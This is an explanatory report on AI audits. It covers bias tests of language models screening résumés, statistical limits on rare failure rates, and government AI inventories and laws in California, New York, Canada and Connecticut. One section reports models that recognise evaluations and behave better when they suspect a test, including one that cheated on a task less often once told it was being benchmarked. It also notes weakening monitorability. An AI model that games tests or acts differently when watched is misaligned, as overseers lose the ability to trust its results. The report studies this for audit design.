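The impact ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. In a 2004 field experiment, which Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Applicants with distinctively White names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67. The gap in callback rates was only about 3.2 percentage points, because employers called back few applicants in either group. A tool that selected 50 percent of White applicants and 46.8 percent of Black applicants would have the same gap but a comfortable ratio of 0.94.

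The law lets an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the New York City census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino reproduce, American Indian women, Pacific Islander women and women of two or more races are among the groups that would fall below that threshold. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also complain that the audit covers only the tool's output. It doesn't show who got the job after the interviews, and auditors mostly have to accept the data their client gives them.

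### Language models in the recruiter's chair

Gaebler and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, so their study is mainly of historical interest, but later work has followed a similar design. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the job requirements and each applicant's résumé and interview transcript, and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

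The impact ratio depended on which recommendation scores counted as selection. When only a 5 counted, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, it selected White applicants more often, and when a 3 was enough, it selected the groups at nearly equal rates. The estimates were imprecise, so some of this variation may be chance, but an employer could choose a cut-off to get a more favorable ratio.

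They then ran a correspondence experiment, a method social scientists have used for about fifty years to detect discrimination by people. They made eight versions of each real application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar clues. Because the qualifications stay the same, any systematic difference in the ratings has to come from those clues, whereas a low ratio could also reflect differences in qualifications. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which on average rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

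When Gaebler and colleagues removed applicants' names and pronouns, the impact ratios barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still infer race and gender quite accurately from what was left.

Gao and colleagues tested whether such results hold across generations of models. They had 14 models act as a human resources manager and gave each one 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and the model answered only "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone screen. The oldest model, a GPT-3.5 version from May 2023, said yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names. An earlier field experiment found a slightly smaller gap, 1.6 points, among human recruiters at 108 of the largest American companies. None of the 13 later models significantly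 favored White names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The 2023 model also favored men, by 1.92 points, while most later ones favored women, in one case by 5.8 points.

Gaebler and colleagues found that a later version of GPT-3.5 favored minority applicants. The two studies used different versions, jobs and question formats, so their results can both be right. But an employer who had read only one of the papers would have had the wrong idea of how a product called GPT-3.5 might treat its own applicants.

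In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report the largest recent test of the method itself. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about applicants for jobs, loans and emergency medical care. Only the names varied. Each model rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, the models answered yes 56 percent of the time, and the gap between groups was 0.2 percentage points.

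A finding of no bias is informative only if the test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in some rankings and checked whether their method recovered them. It recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50, but could not distinguish a planted 0.10 from zero. This check is good practice for any bias audit, but Local Law 144 does not require it.

They also found that the order of the candidates mattered. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, roughly twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, though the data are too noisy to prove that the order effect is larger. In one check, rewording the instructions seemed to produce a gap of 0.32 points against Black names, but they then noticed that the Black and White names had been attached to different applications. After they corrected for that, the gap was about 0.01.

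By contrast, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found large effects when it varied the wording of job postings across six models whose weights anyone can download. "Agentic" wording, which stresses qualities such as drive and independence, lowered the scores the models gave to female candidates. Coded exclusionary wording lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation, the effects were about 0.31 for gender and 0.65 to 0.76 for race. Most of this came from prompts that stated the candidate's demographic group, which résumés seldom do. That may be why audits using only names find much smaller effects.

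The bias audit carries over to a language model that screens résumés. It runs without trouble, gives interpretable numbers, and has detected a real change between generations of models. It is also easier to run than a test of human recruiters. Cen and Alur point out that testing a company's recruiters means gathering them all and having them judge a set of applications, while anyone with access can query an AI system thousands of times. Invented applicants also isolate the effect of a name, which the historical data preferred by the city cannot do. Ideally, an auditor would use both, since only the historical data include the people who really applied.

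### Accuracy is the harder half

None of the studies by Gaebler and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, or Vohra and Ravikiran measured whether the models chose good employees. Gaebler and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much the ratings reflect an applicant's qualifications. They informally observed that the candidates with the highest ratings tended to have more experience and more polished answers, but did not investigate further.

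The accuracy of hiring tools has always been hard to measure, because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Older screening tools came with an error rate, measured against past ratings by people, but a language model does not. An employer can get one by having recruiters rate a few hundred applications and comparing their ratings with the model's. That would show how closely the model matches the recruiters, whose judgments may be biased, as Amsterdam's old case files were.

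### When a changed prompt makes a new tool

An auditor of a narrow tool tests a fixed system, but an employer using a language model can rewrite its instructions in a minute, and the developer may replace the model itself. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that language models need a separate audit for each application. If every edit to the instructions counted as a new application, each audit would be out of date within a week.

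The evidence suggests that ordinary rewording matters little. Gaebler and colleagues made four new versions of their prompt by having GPT-4 translate it into a foreign language and back, and the differences between groups stayed much the same. The pattern also held when they dropped the interview transcripts, added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two rewordings in hiring and found no effect on the gap between Black and White names. One study covers a single old model and the other a single field, so the results are reassuring but not conclusive.

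Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models favored White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no measurable gap in 2026. An audit from one year could easily be wrong about the next year's model. The job posting, which changes with every vacancy, may also affect the results if the effects in *Linguistic Triggers* hold up.

A workable rule would be to treat a new model, task or form of output as a new tool, and to accept small prompt edits after a quick check on a stored set of test applications. Regulators would have to write that rule, because an annual deadline is not tied to these changes. A new form of output should count because a tool that passes when it rates candidates one by one may behave differently when it ranks them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal, but they caution that passing in one format does not certify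 a tool for the others.

### An assistant with nobody to select

A chat assistant helps users one at a time and doesn't choose among them, so there is no selection rate to put into the ratio. A researcher who wants to compare groups has to invent a decision for the assistant to make.

Alexander, Li and colleagues (November 2026) tested for bias on a large scale in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They took everyday activities from the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their days, and had GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each with two reasonable options. For a child with a fever, for example, the options were to give medicine or to call a nurse. They then created 20 personas for each group, such as 20 Black personas and 20 Asian ones, and had the model choose as each persona would. For each scenario, they measured the gap between the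 highest and lowest group's rates of choosing an option. The atlas contains 506 scenarios with a significant gap, spread over all 17 areas of daily life in the survey.

Some of the gaps were very large. Only 25 percent of the "very conservative" personas filled in the census online, while every persona in the other political groups did. Every non-binary persona made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In nearly half of the scenarios, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice. When Alexander and colleagues ran 306 of the scenarios on two other models, from Google and Alibaba, the groups ranked in the same order in more than 90 percent of them.

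Of the work described here, this comes closest to extending a group comparison beyond a defined decision. It also shows that the impact ratio relies on one outcome being better than the other. Being selected for an interview is good for the applicant, so a lower rate is a disadvantage. Filling in the census online is not clearly better than doing it on paper. If "online" counts as the selection, the very conservative personas have an impact ratio of 0.25 and look disadvantaged. If "paper" does, their rate is 75 percent, and every other group has a rate and a ratio of 0. Alexander and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting rates, which gives 0.75 either way, but the difference doesn't show who, if anyone, is worse off.

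A regulator also cannot use the atlas to estimate how common bias is, because the method deliberately searches for gaps. If a scenario did not produce one, the software could write up to three more, and Alexander and colleagues did not adjust their significance tests for the extra attempts. The personas also state their group, whereas a real assistant would have to infer it from what it knows about the user.

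In the same study, 500 American adults compared pairs of cases and chose the one that more urgently needed review. People who saw the same pair agreed 52.9 percent of the time, only slightly more often than chance. Participants gave higher priority to larger gaps between political groups, but not to larger gaps between racial or gender groups. Some dismissed a gap because it matched their own stereotype. One scenario portrayed women as more likely than men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door, and one participant objected to the portrayal while another found it realistic. It is hard to see how anyone could set a threshold like the four-fifths rule for cases like these.

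Small gaps may still add up to real harm that an audit of one decision at a time would miss. An assistant that assumes a Native American user prefers informal channels might phone a clinic instead of booking online and text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate. Alexander and colleagues point out that the user would then have fewer records to support a later refund request or complaint.

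### Counting failures that have not happened

A capability evaluation tests what a general-purpose model can do, including dangerous things, independent of any particular use. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can break into a hospital's network has no applicants to compare and no record of past outcomes from which to calculate a rate, so testers have to give the model tasks and observe what it does. One success shows that the model has the ability, but even a thousand failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks it, because other testers with better prompts or software might have succeeded.

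Regulators may also want to know how often a model does something it shouldn't, such as helping with a request it ought to refuse. Ordinary statistics can give a limited answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 0.1 percent and 3,000 tests, that chance is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. So if 3,000 independent tests produce no failures, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. When no test fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent.

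A failure rate limit of 0.1 percent may be far too high for frontier models. If people used an assistant a million times a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost a thousand failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and somebody has to judge each answer correctly.

The tests also have to be independent, since 3,000 slight variations on one question are closer to one test than to 3,000. Above all, they have to resemble real use, which includes people trying to make the model fail. Attackers reword a request until it works, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence that the model can withstand them.

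Narrow tools can also fail this condition, as Amsterdam's did when the city moved from old applications to live ones. But the city could have compared the old and live applicants on the model's 15 features, whereas no short list of features describes everything people will type into an assistant.

Auditors can still turn some of this into a requirement they know how to check. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) draw on their own audits under the New York City law. They argue that an audit needs criteria that allow a clear verdict on the available evidence, unlike an impact assessment, which ends in an open list of risks. The claim "The model will not cause a catastrophe" fails that standard, but "The developer ran 3,000 tests on requests sampled from real use, and outside reviewers found no failure" could meet it. The auditor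 would then be certifying the developer's procedure, which is a much weaker assurance than certifying the first claim.

### Models that notice the test

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. This figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Tests of a risk score don't have this problem because the score cannot distinguish a test from real use. None of the 15 features in Amsterdam's model indicated whether an application was real, so the same facts gave the same score either way.

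There are signs that some models behave differently when they notice a test. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator examine transcripts of the model's behavioral audits with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal state. In 43 percent of the transcripts, a judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped something the model did, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the behavior changed, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

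A small experiment suggests how much a model's behavior can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered a single artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

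If a model behaved well whenever it suspected a test, the tests would set a weaker limit on its rate of rare failures. Suppose it suspected 90 percent of 3,000 tests. Only the other 300 would be evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If it suspected all 3,000, the tests would set no limit.

Models can also recognize bias audits as tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names that suggested different races, the models ranked them all equally every time. When asked afterwards, without any hint, what the request had been for, the models described such comparisons as fairness or bias tests in 89 percent of cases. An auditor therefore cannot infer from a perfect tie in an obvious test how the model would rank real applicants. When Vohra and Ravikiran instead mixed strong and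 weak applications and balanced the names across them, only 2 percent of the answers mentioned a fairness test. Résumé screening is narrow enough to disguise a test this way, but it is much harder to fake a convincing opportunity to attack a power grid.

Cen and Alur argued in 2024 that querying an AI system is more trustworthy than testing human recruiters, because people can hide their preferences while a system's answers are bound to match its behavior in practice. That holds for a risk score, but not for a frontier model that changes its behavior when it detects a test. They set the minimum for a meaningful audit at "black-box" access, which lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs. Anthropic's figures came from examining the model's internals, which takes deeper access and skills that bias auditors have had no reason to learn.

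Regulators could instead rely more on monitoring models after release, with a second AI system reviewing an agent's actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

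## Government inventories and audits: California, New York and Canada

An auditor can test a tool only after finding out that somebody uses it. Several governments started with their own agencies, because they can order an agency to answer questions and can open its records. They set rules for the automated systems their agencies run, and some compiled inventories, or official lists, of those systems. Any lessons about oversight that governments learned from a decade of risk scores should be easiest to see here. Auditors and journalists have compared several of the inventories with the tools that agencies actually had, and most matched poorly.

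### What California asked its agencies to find

Assembly Bill 302, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023, gave California's technology department until September 2024 to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that a state agency had proposed or was developing, buying or using (LegiScan, *Department of Technology*, 2023). The department must report to two legislative committees every year until 2029. For each system, it must describe the decision, the alternatives, any research on whether the system works, the personal data involved, and the agency's steps to limit risks such as bias.

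This law defines an automated decision system as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, that issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". The output must assist or replace a person's discretionary decision and materially affect people. The definition excludes spam filters, calculators and databases. A system is high-risk if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as a decision about housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice.

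Amsterdam's fraud score would easily have met this definition. An essay-length answer from a chatbot is harder to classify because it is not obviously "simplified", although the word "including" leaves room for outputs other than the three named. In 2024 the legislature added a definition of AI that is broad enough to cover generative systems, but the amended text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) keeps the "simplified output" test unchanged.

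The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells agencies that generative AI counts under the test. Its example is a system that ranks and scores résumés, where an employee relies on the score to advance or reject applicants. It tells agencies that are unsure how to read the statute to ask their own lawyers.

### From none to eight

The California Department of Technology (2025) listed no high-risk systems in its first report. It had sent the definition to 204 agencies, followed by weekly reminders, and 198 replied.

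The newsroom CalMatters pointed out two obvious omissions. The state's prisons used COMPAS, which scores incarcerated people from an interview and their records. Over the Christmas and New Year holidays of 2020, the employment department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after a Thomson Reuters tool gave claimants fraud scores. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. Both agencies had told the technology department that they used nothing high-risk. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies interpret the law for themselves and that his department knows only what they report. He added that even when an agency has a contract for a tool, the department does not know whether or how the agency uses it.

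The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (June 2026), covers a survey of 182 agencies and lists six systems in use, one in development and one that its owner had dropped. The prison and parole service uses three of the six: COMPAS, a separate score from 1 to 5 that predicts rearrest for a felony within three years of release, and a tool that recommends sanctions for parole violations. California State University uses two, one to flag cheating in remote exams and the other to flag essays that AI may have written. The sixth is the employment department's fraud detector, again from Thomson Reuters.

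The department had changed its procedure. Staff checked each submission, drew up questions and met the agencies that had reported a system. They asked whether its automated features were switched on, whether it affected individual people, in which area of life, and whether its output was simple and led to an immediate decision or was more complex and fed into a longer review. Agencies could then amend their answers or report a system they had left out.

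*California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters story republished by the San Diego broadcaster KPBS, reports that the department credited this closer questioning for the longer list. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the report describes interviews only with agencies that had already named a system, and it documents withdrawals as the result. Ten agencies named 15 systems at some stage, and six of them then withdrew seven. The California Science Center, for example, found that the AI features of its cameras were disabled, and the finance department concluded that software for analysing bills affected no individual. The interviews made the list shorter and probably more accurate.

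Something else must have led the prisons and the employment department to change their answers from the year before. The chance to add systems late, the press coverage, or conversations the report doesn't mention may have helped. The report also describes no interviews with the 165 agencies that reported nothing, although the problem with the first inventory was that agencies had wrongly answered "none".

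The eight entries give little detail, and none includes an error rate or a comparison between groups. An auditor would learn more from Amsterdam's published file on one abandoned tool than from this whole inventory. The employment department writes that it would analyse and correct bias "if any biases were detected", but doesn't say how it looks for bias. The university acknowledges studies in which AI-writing detectors wrongly flagged students, especially non-native writers of English, but gives no figure for its own students. A prisoner who disputes the automated rearrest score must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record, because the prison service cannot change the score.

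### A hiring assistant on the list, a general assistant off it

Two of the inventory's eight entries use general-purpose models. In spring 2025, one California State University campus began developing a customized GPT, a version of OpenAI's model with standing instructions for one job, to identify applicants who met the minimum qualifications for a post. The university dropped the project that October, but the inventory still lists it. The state's cannabis regulator is developing a tool that sends an OpenAI model a picture of a product's packaging and a prompt containing the regulator's rules, then reports whether the packaging might illegally appeal to children.

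The most prominent missing system is Poppy, an assistant that the technology department built for state employees. The department's web page *Poppy* dates the pilot to September 2025, and its *Poppy* (2026) announced that every department could use the assistant from July 1, 2026, with a choice of models from several companies. KPBS reports that employees can use it to draft documents, research policy and build their own AI tools. The university's contract with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT is also missing.

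| System | Output | Decision about somebody | In the June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customized GPT for job applications | Whether an applicant meets the minimum qualifications | Who goes on to the next stage of hiring | Yes, as discontinued |
| Cannabis packaging analyser | Whether a package may break the rules | Whether a licensed business complies | Yes, in development |
| Poppy | Drafts, research, whatever else staff ask for | None fixed in advance | No |
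| California State University's ChatGPT | Whatever users ask for | None fixed in advance | No |

The statute's wording fits this pattern. The two listed tools each give a short verdict that helps somebody decide about an applicant or a business, while the two absent ones have no set output and aren't tied to a particular decision. This explanation is an inference, because the report gives no reason for either absence. The agencies chose what to submit and had overlooked COMPAS a year earlier, so perhaps nobody considered Poppy. Poppy's newness is a weaker explanation, because the law covers systems still in development and the report includes a project that ended in October 2025, after Poppy's pilot had begun.

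If the inference is right, the older definition carries over to a general-purpose model only when an agency gives it a single task, which matches the theory and the hiring audits. The cannabis regulator did a version of the old accuracy check by comparing the model's assessments of hundreds of images with those of its inspectors. It called the results "very comparable" but published no figure. It also plans quarterly reviews for drift (gradual change in performance) and hallucinations (invented statements).

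The boundary may be hard to police from now on. *Poppy-California's Digital Assistant* (2026), a California Department of Technology notice to departments, advertises customized workspaces and links to existing systems. A personnel officer could presumably set up a workspace that sorts job applicants, much as the university campus tried to do. The law would then seem to apply, but unlike with a fraud detector, no one would have bought a new product, and the chief information officer who answers the annual survey might never hear of it.

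Poppy may still have been assessed, despite its absence from the older inventory. In 2023 Newsom ordered a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, with its own definition and risk assessment form. The technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy, calling disclosure a security risk, so outsiders cannot check whether the newer list is any better than the older one. The cannabis tool went through both processes, and its entry mentions a generative AI risk assessment that the department reviewed. California thus added new rules alongside the old ones and made the same department responsible for both. That department now also helps define which models count as frontier.

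### What auditors found in New York City

New York City has a longer record than California. In 2019 Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer and ordered policies for the ethical use of algorithmic tools. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office also audits city agencies, reviewed the city's use of AI from January 2019 to November 2022. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that the mayor's order lasted 25 months, during which the city set up a way for agencies to report their tools but wrote no policies on using them fairly and no procedure for complaints. Mayor Eric Adams abolished the post in 2022 and created a central Office of Technology and Innovation. The City Council kept most of the reporting duty in law.

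The reports were incomplete. Agencies told the city about 23 tools in 2020, and the city published 16. The education department had not reported software that uses AI to build personalized lesson plans. The probation department had reported its tools, but the city decided they did not have to be disclosed. The buildings department used no AI itself but let approved facade inspectors use it. It did not know which tools the inspectors had, and it said overseeing them was not its job.

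DiNapoli's auditors examined four agencies and found that none had a formal policy for tracking the purposes and outcomes of its tools. The police pointed out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had evaluated their facial recognition software, but the auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed that evaluation or decided how accurate the software needed to be. The children's services agency did better, keeping detailed records and showing the steps it had taken to address bias in a model that selects child welfare investigations for extra review.

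An audit like this can use a government's policy, training records and test results to establish whether it had capacity, but not whether that capacity would have helped with general-purpose models. Comparing how the city's children's services and buildings departments handled the same new task might show that, but nobody seems to have tried it.

The audit affects how to interpret later results. If the city handles language models badly, that is weak evidence against transfer, because outside one or two agencies there was little experience to transfer. For the same reason, its older experience could not explain much of any success.

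Smart Cities Dive reports that a follow-up by DiNapoli's office, published on August 27, 2026, found that the city had only partially implemented each of the three earlier recommendations. The technology office had still not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, and agencies disagreed about what counted as AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that agencies still reported their own tools and that risk assessments were voluntary.

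New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) describes a 2023 plan with 37 actions. The city had also defined AI, convened a steering committee and issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, and it replied to the auditors that its March report documented a record number of tools. The City Council had ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability for June 2026, which had six budgeted positions but had announced no work when Route Fifty reported on the follow-up. The city therefore issued its guidance on generative AI before it had finished the basic controls for its older tools, and it had little settled local practice to draw on.

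The New York City Comptroller (2025), whose office is separate from DiNapoli's, audited MyCity, an online portal for city services on which the city had spent $100 million. The auditors concluded that the portal's AI chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The Office of Technology and Innovation, which oversees other agencies' AI, was responsible for the project. The auditors blamed poor project management and poor oversight of contracts, either of which can also cause an ordinary website to fail, so the case does not prove that experience with older tools fails to carry over.

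### The state inventory

DiNapoli then audited the state government's use of AI, as Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* reported in April 2025. State agencies' uses of AI included monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driver's license applications. According to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, the state's AI policy was eight pages long, had two sentences on managing bias, and referred agencies to federal policies for detail. None of the four audited agencies had its own procedures for approving AI or had periodically checked its tools for accuracy and bias. The motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition software from the policy, although the state's technology office disagreed.

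The state had no inventory at the time, and the auditors predicted that the one it was planning would miss some systems, partly because agencies had received no training in recognizing AI. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reports that the first inventory, published on December 30, 2025, listed 19 programs from 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies. The technology office attached a disclaimer that it had not independently validated the entries. Its director, Dru Rai, conceded at a budget hearing that the list was probably smaller than it should be.

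Reporters at New York Focus found gaps in the inventory by comparing it with contract records and public announcements. The motor vehicles department had reported two AI tools but not its facial recognition software, which it had used since 2010 and which the auditors had criticized only months earlier. The State Police were missing from the inventory, although they had a contract for Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service that the state's homeland security agency did report. The inventory also left out AI chatbots used by at least seven county social services departments.

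New York's legal definition was broad enough to cover such tools. The amendment published by the New York State Senate defines an AI system to include machine learning, large language models and generative AI, wherever the system may "directly impact the public". It has no "simplified output" test. State of New York's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025) is presented as a comprehensive list of the systems that directly affect the public, and its 19 entries include Google Translate and companion robots for older people. Yet the list missed facial recognition technology that was fifteen years old, as well as recent chatbots. Rewriting the definition would therefore probably not be enough to fix California's inventory as long as each agency decides for itself what to submit.

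The state's June 2026 policy update shifts more of the work to agencies, which now assess the risks of their tools largely on their own. It also drops a provision under which some agencies, including the Labor Department, would have worked with the technology office. The Labor Department uses Eightfold, a hiring platform that faces a lawsuit over its screening. When a state senator asked Rai about Eightfold, he answered that the department was responsible for the risk. The department had completed an assessment. But if Cohen and Levinthal are right that organisations learn through intensive practice, a central office that reviews few assessments will learn little from them.

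Comparing lists with contracts takes little work, and it works well for narrow tools because the product usually reveals the purpose. A reporter who finds a contract for Dataminr can tell roughly what the police do with it, but a contract for ChatGPT would show that an agency has the model without showing how the agency uses it. An inventory of uses would suit general-purpose models better, because one product could appear in it many times. The federal government already compiles one, and Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* puts the 2025 total at about 3,600 uses. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told New York Focus that federal agencies must also decide whether each use could harm people's rights, privacy, health or safety, and that the entries go through several stages of review.

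### Rules that never took effect

New York's legislature had tried to require much more than a list. New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), known as the LOADinG Act, covered any software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions. An agency could not use such software for public benefits, or where it would materially affect people's rights, safety or welfare, unless a trained person with the power to change the outcome kept reviewing it. The agency also had to complete an impact assessment before use and again every two years, testing for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and foreseeable misuse. It had to publish the results and switch off any system that produced discriminatory outcomes.

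Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2024 and signed amendments removing these duties two months later. The legislature passed them again in a modified form, and the same thing happened:

| Signed | Impact assessments and human review | Public lists |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Required from December 2025 | One disclosure to the legislature |
| February 2025 | Repealed | Yearly inventory of AI systems, and a list of tools used in employment decisions |
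| December 2025 | Assessments restored, human review partly, from December 2026 | Second inventory added, for automated decision tools |
| February 2026 | Repealed | Second inventory dropped, first one kept |

The last repeal is in the first section of a New York State Senate bill (2026), which deletes all of the restored rules. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, points out that the requirements for impact assessments and human review never bound any agency. The institute objects to another part of the act, which stops agencies from transferring employees' existing duties to AI, but its account of the amendments matches the bills. Lawmakers have kept that part and extended it to most public employers in the state. The governor and legislative leaders negotiated the changes in private, so the reasons are mostly unknown, though the sponsor described some of the original provisions as unnecessarily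 burdensome in the memorandum for the first repeal.

New York has less practice in assessing automated decisions than a count of its statutes would suggest. The LOADinG Act never made an agency write an assessment, so it gave officials no practice in judging one. In December 2025, the state published its 19 unvalidated inventory entries and Governor Hochul announced reporting rules for frontier developers.

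### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government has had rules of this kind in force for longer. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets administrative policy for federal departments, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and required departments to comply from April 2020. The original directive applied to systems that make or recommend an administrative decision about a client. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects somebody's rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit.

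Before such a system goes into operation, the department fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that produces a score. Some questions add points for risk. They cover the reasons for automating, how hard the algorithm is to explain, the kind of data, and whether the effects of a decision are lasting or reversible. Others give credit for precautions, such as consulting experts, testing the data for bias and letting people challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the available credit, the system's risk score drops by 15 percent. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 percent.

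If a system that screens benefit claims scores 54 percent for risk, it falls in Level III, where a person must make the final decision. With enough precautions, the score drops to 0.85 × 54, or about 46 percent, which puts the system in Level II, where it may decide without direct human involvement. Under the directive, the level also determines other duties, including outside review, how detailed an explanation clients receive, and, at Level IV, approval by the Treasury Board. Departments must publish the assessment results.

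Canada's questionnaire takes officials much more work to complete than an American inventory, and it gives them a reason to add precautions before launch. But it depends on their own answers and on having a specific decision to describe. An official can say whether the refusal of a benefit is reversible and how long the harm would last, but can't answer those questions for a chat assistant that thousands of colleagues will use for letters, summaries and code. The department could complete a separate questionnaire for each use of the assistant if it knew about each one.

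The Treasury Board's staff responded to ChatGPT with a separate guide to generative AI for federal institutions, first published in September 2023. It advises employees on privacy, accuracy, bias and telling people when they are dealing with AI. It also reminds departments that the directive still applies if they use generative AI to make or support an administrative decision, and warns that the technology may not suit such decisions. Unlike the directive, the guide is not binding and has no scores or levels. Canada therefore ended up with a split much like California's, in which the older rules apply to administrative decisions and looser guidance covers other uses.

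The Canadian government also tried to regulate private companies. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. AIDA would have placed duties on those responsible for "high-impact" systems, but left much of the detail, including which systems counted as high-impact, to later regulations. In late 2023 the industry minister proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems. If the amended bill had become law, Canada would have been an unusually good place to study whether regulatory experience carries over, because a government that had used scored assessments for several years would have started regulating companies' general-purpose models.

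The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The AI and Data Commissioner it proposed never took office, so no regulator under AIDA could apply what federal departments had learned from the questionnaire to private AI developers.

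## Successive laws compared: Connecticut, Colorado, the European Union and China

Canada never passed a second law to compare with its directive, but several other legislatures have now written two or three AI laws in a row. Comparing these laws shows which definitions, duties and triggers (the facts that make a duty apply) lawmakers kept. The comparison can't prove that anyone learned from experience, because a drafter may copy a clause from another state or keep an old one that nobody objected to. A change that fits a problem officials met while applying the earlier law would be better evidence, but it can exist only if that law was in force.

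### Connecticut starts with its own agencies

Connecticut's first AI law grew partly out of a tool that screened for at-risk children. According to News From The States' *AI is used widely, but lawmakers have set few rules*, an inquiry into how the tool worked concluded that the agency using it never understood it.

The Connecticut bill initially focused on decisions. One draft from the Connecticut General Assembly (2023) defined "automated systems" as software that supports or makes an agency's decisions, and "critical decisions" as those that significantly affect someone's access to things such as education. Lawmakers then dropped both terms. According to IAPP's *Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI*, they also replaced a planned Office of Artificial Intelligence and an advisory board with a working group.

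The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), or SB 1103, which Governor Ned Lamont approved in June 2023, requires the Department of Administrative Services to publish a yearly inventory of every AI system that state agencies use. The inventory records each system's name and vendor, its capabilities and uses, whether it made or informed a decision, and whether an agency assessed its impact beforehand. Since February 2024, no agency may start using an AI system without an impact assessment to ensure that it will not cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. The department must also keep checking systems already in use.

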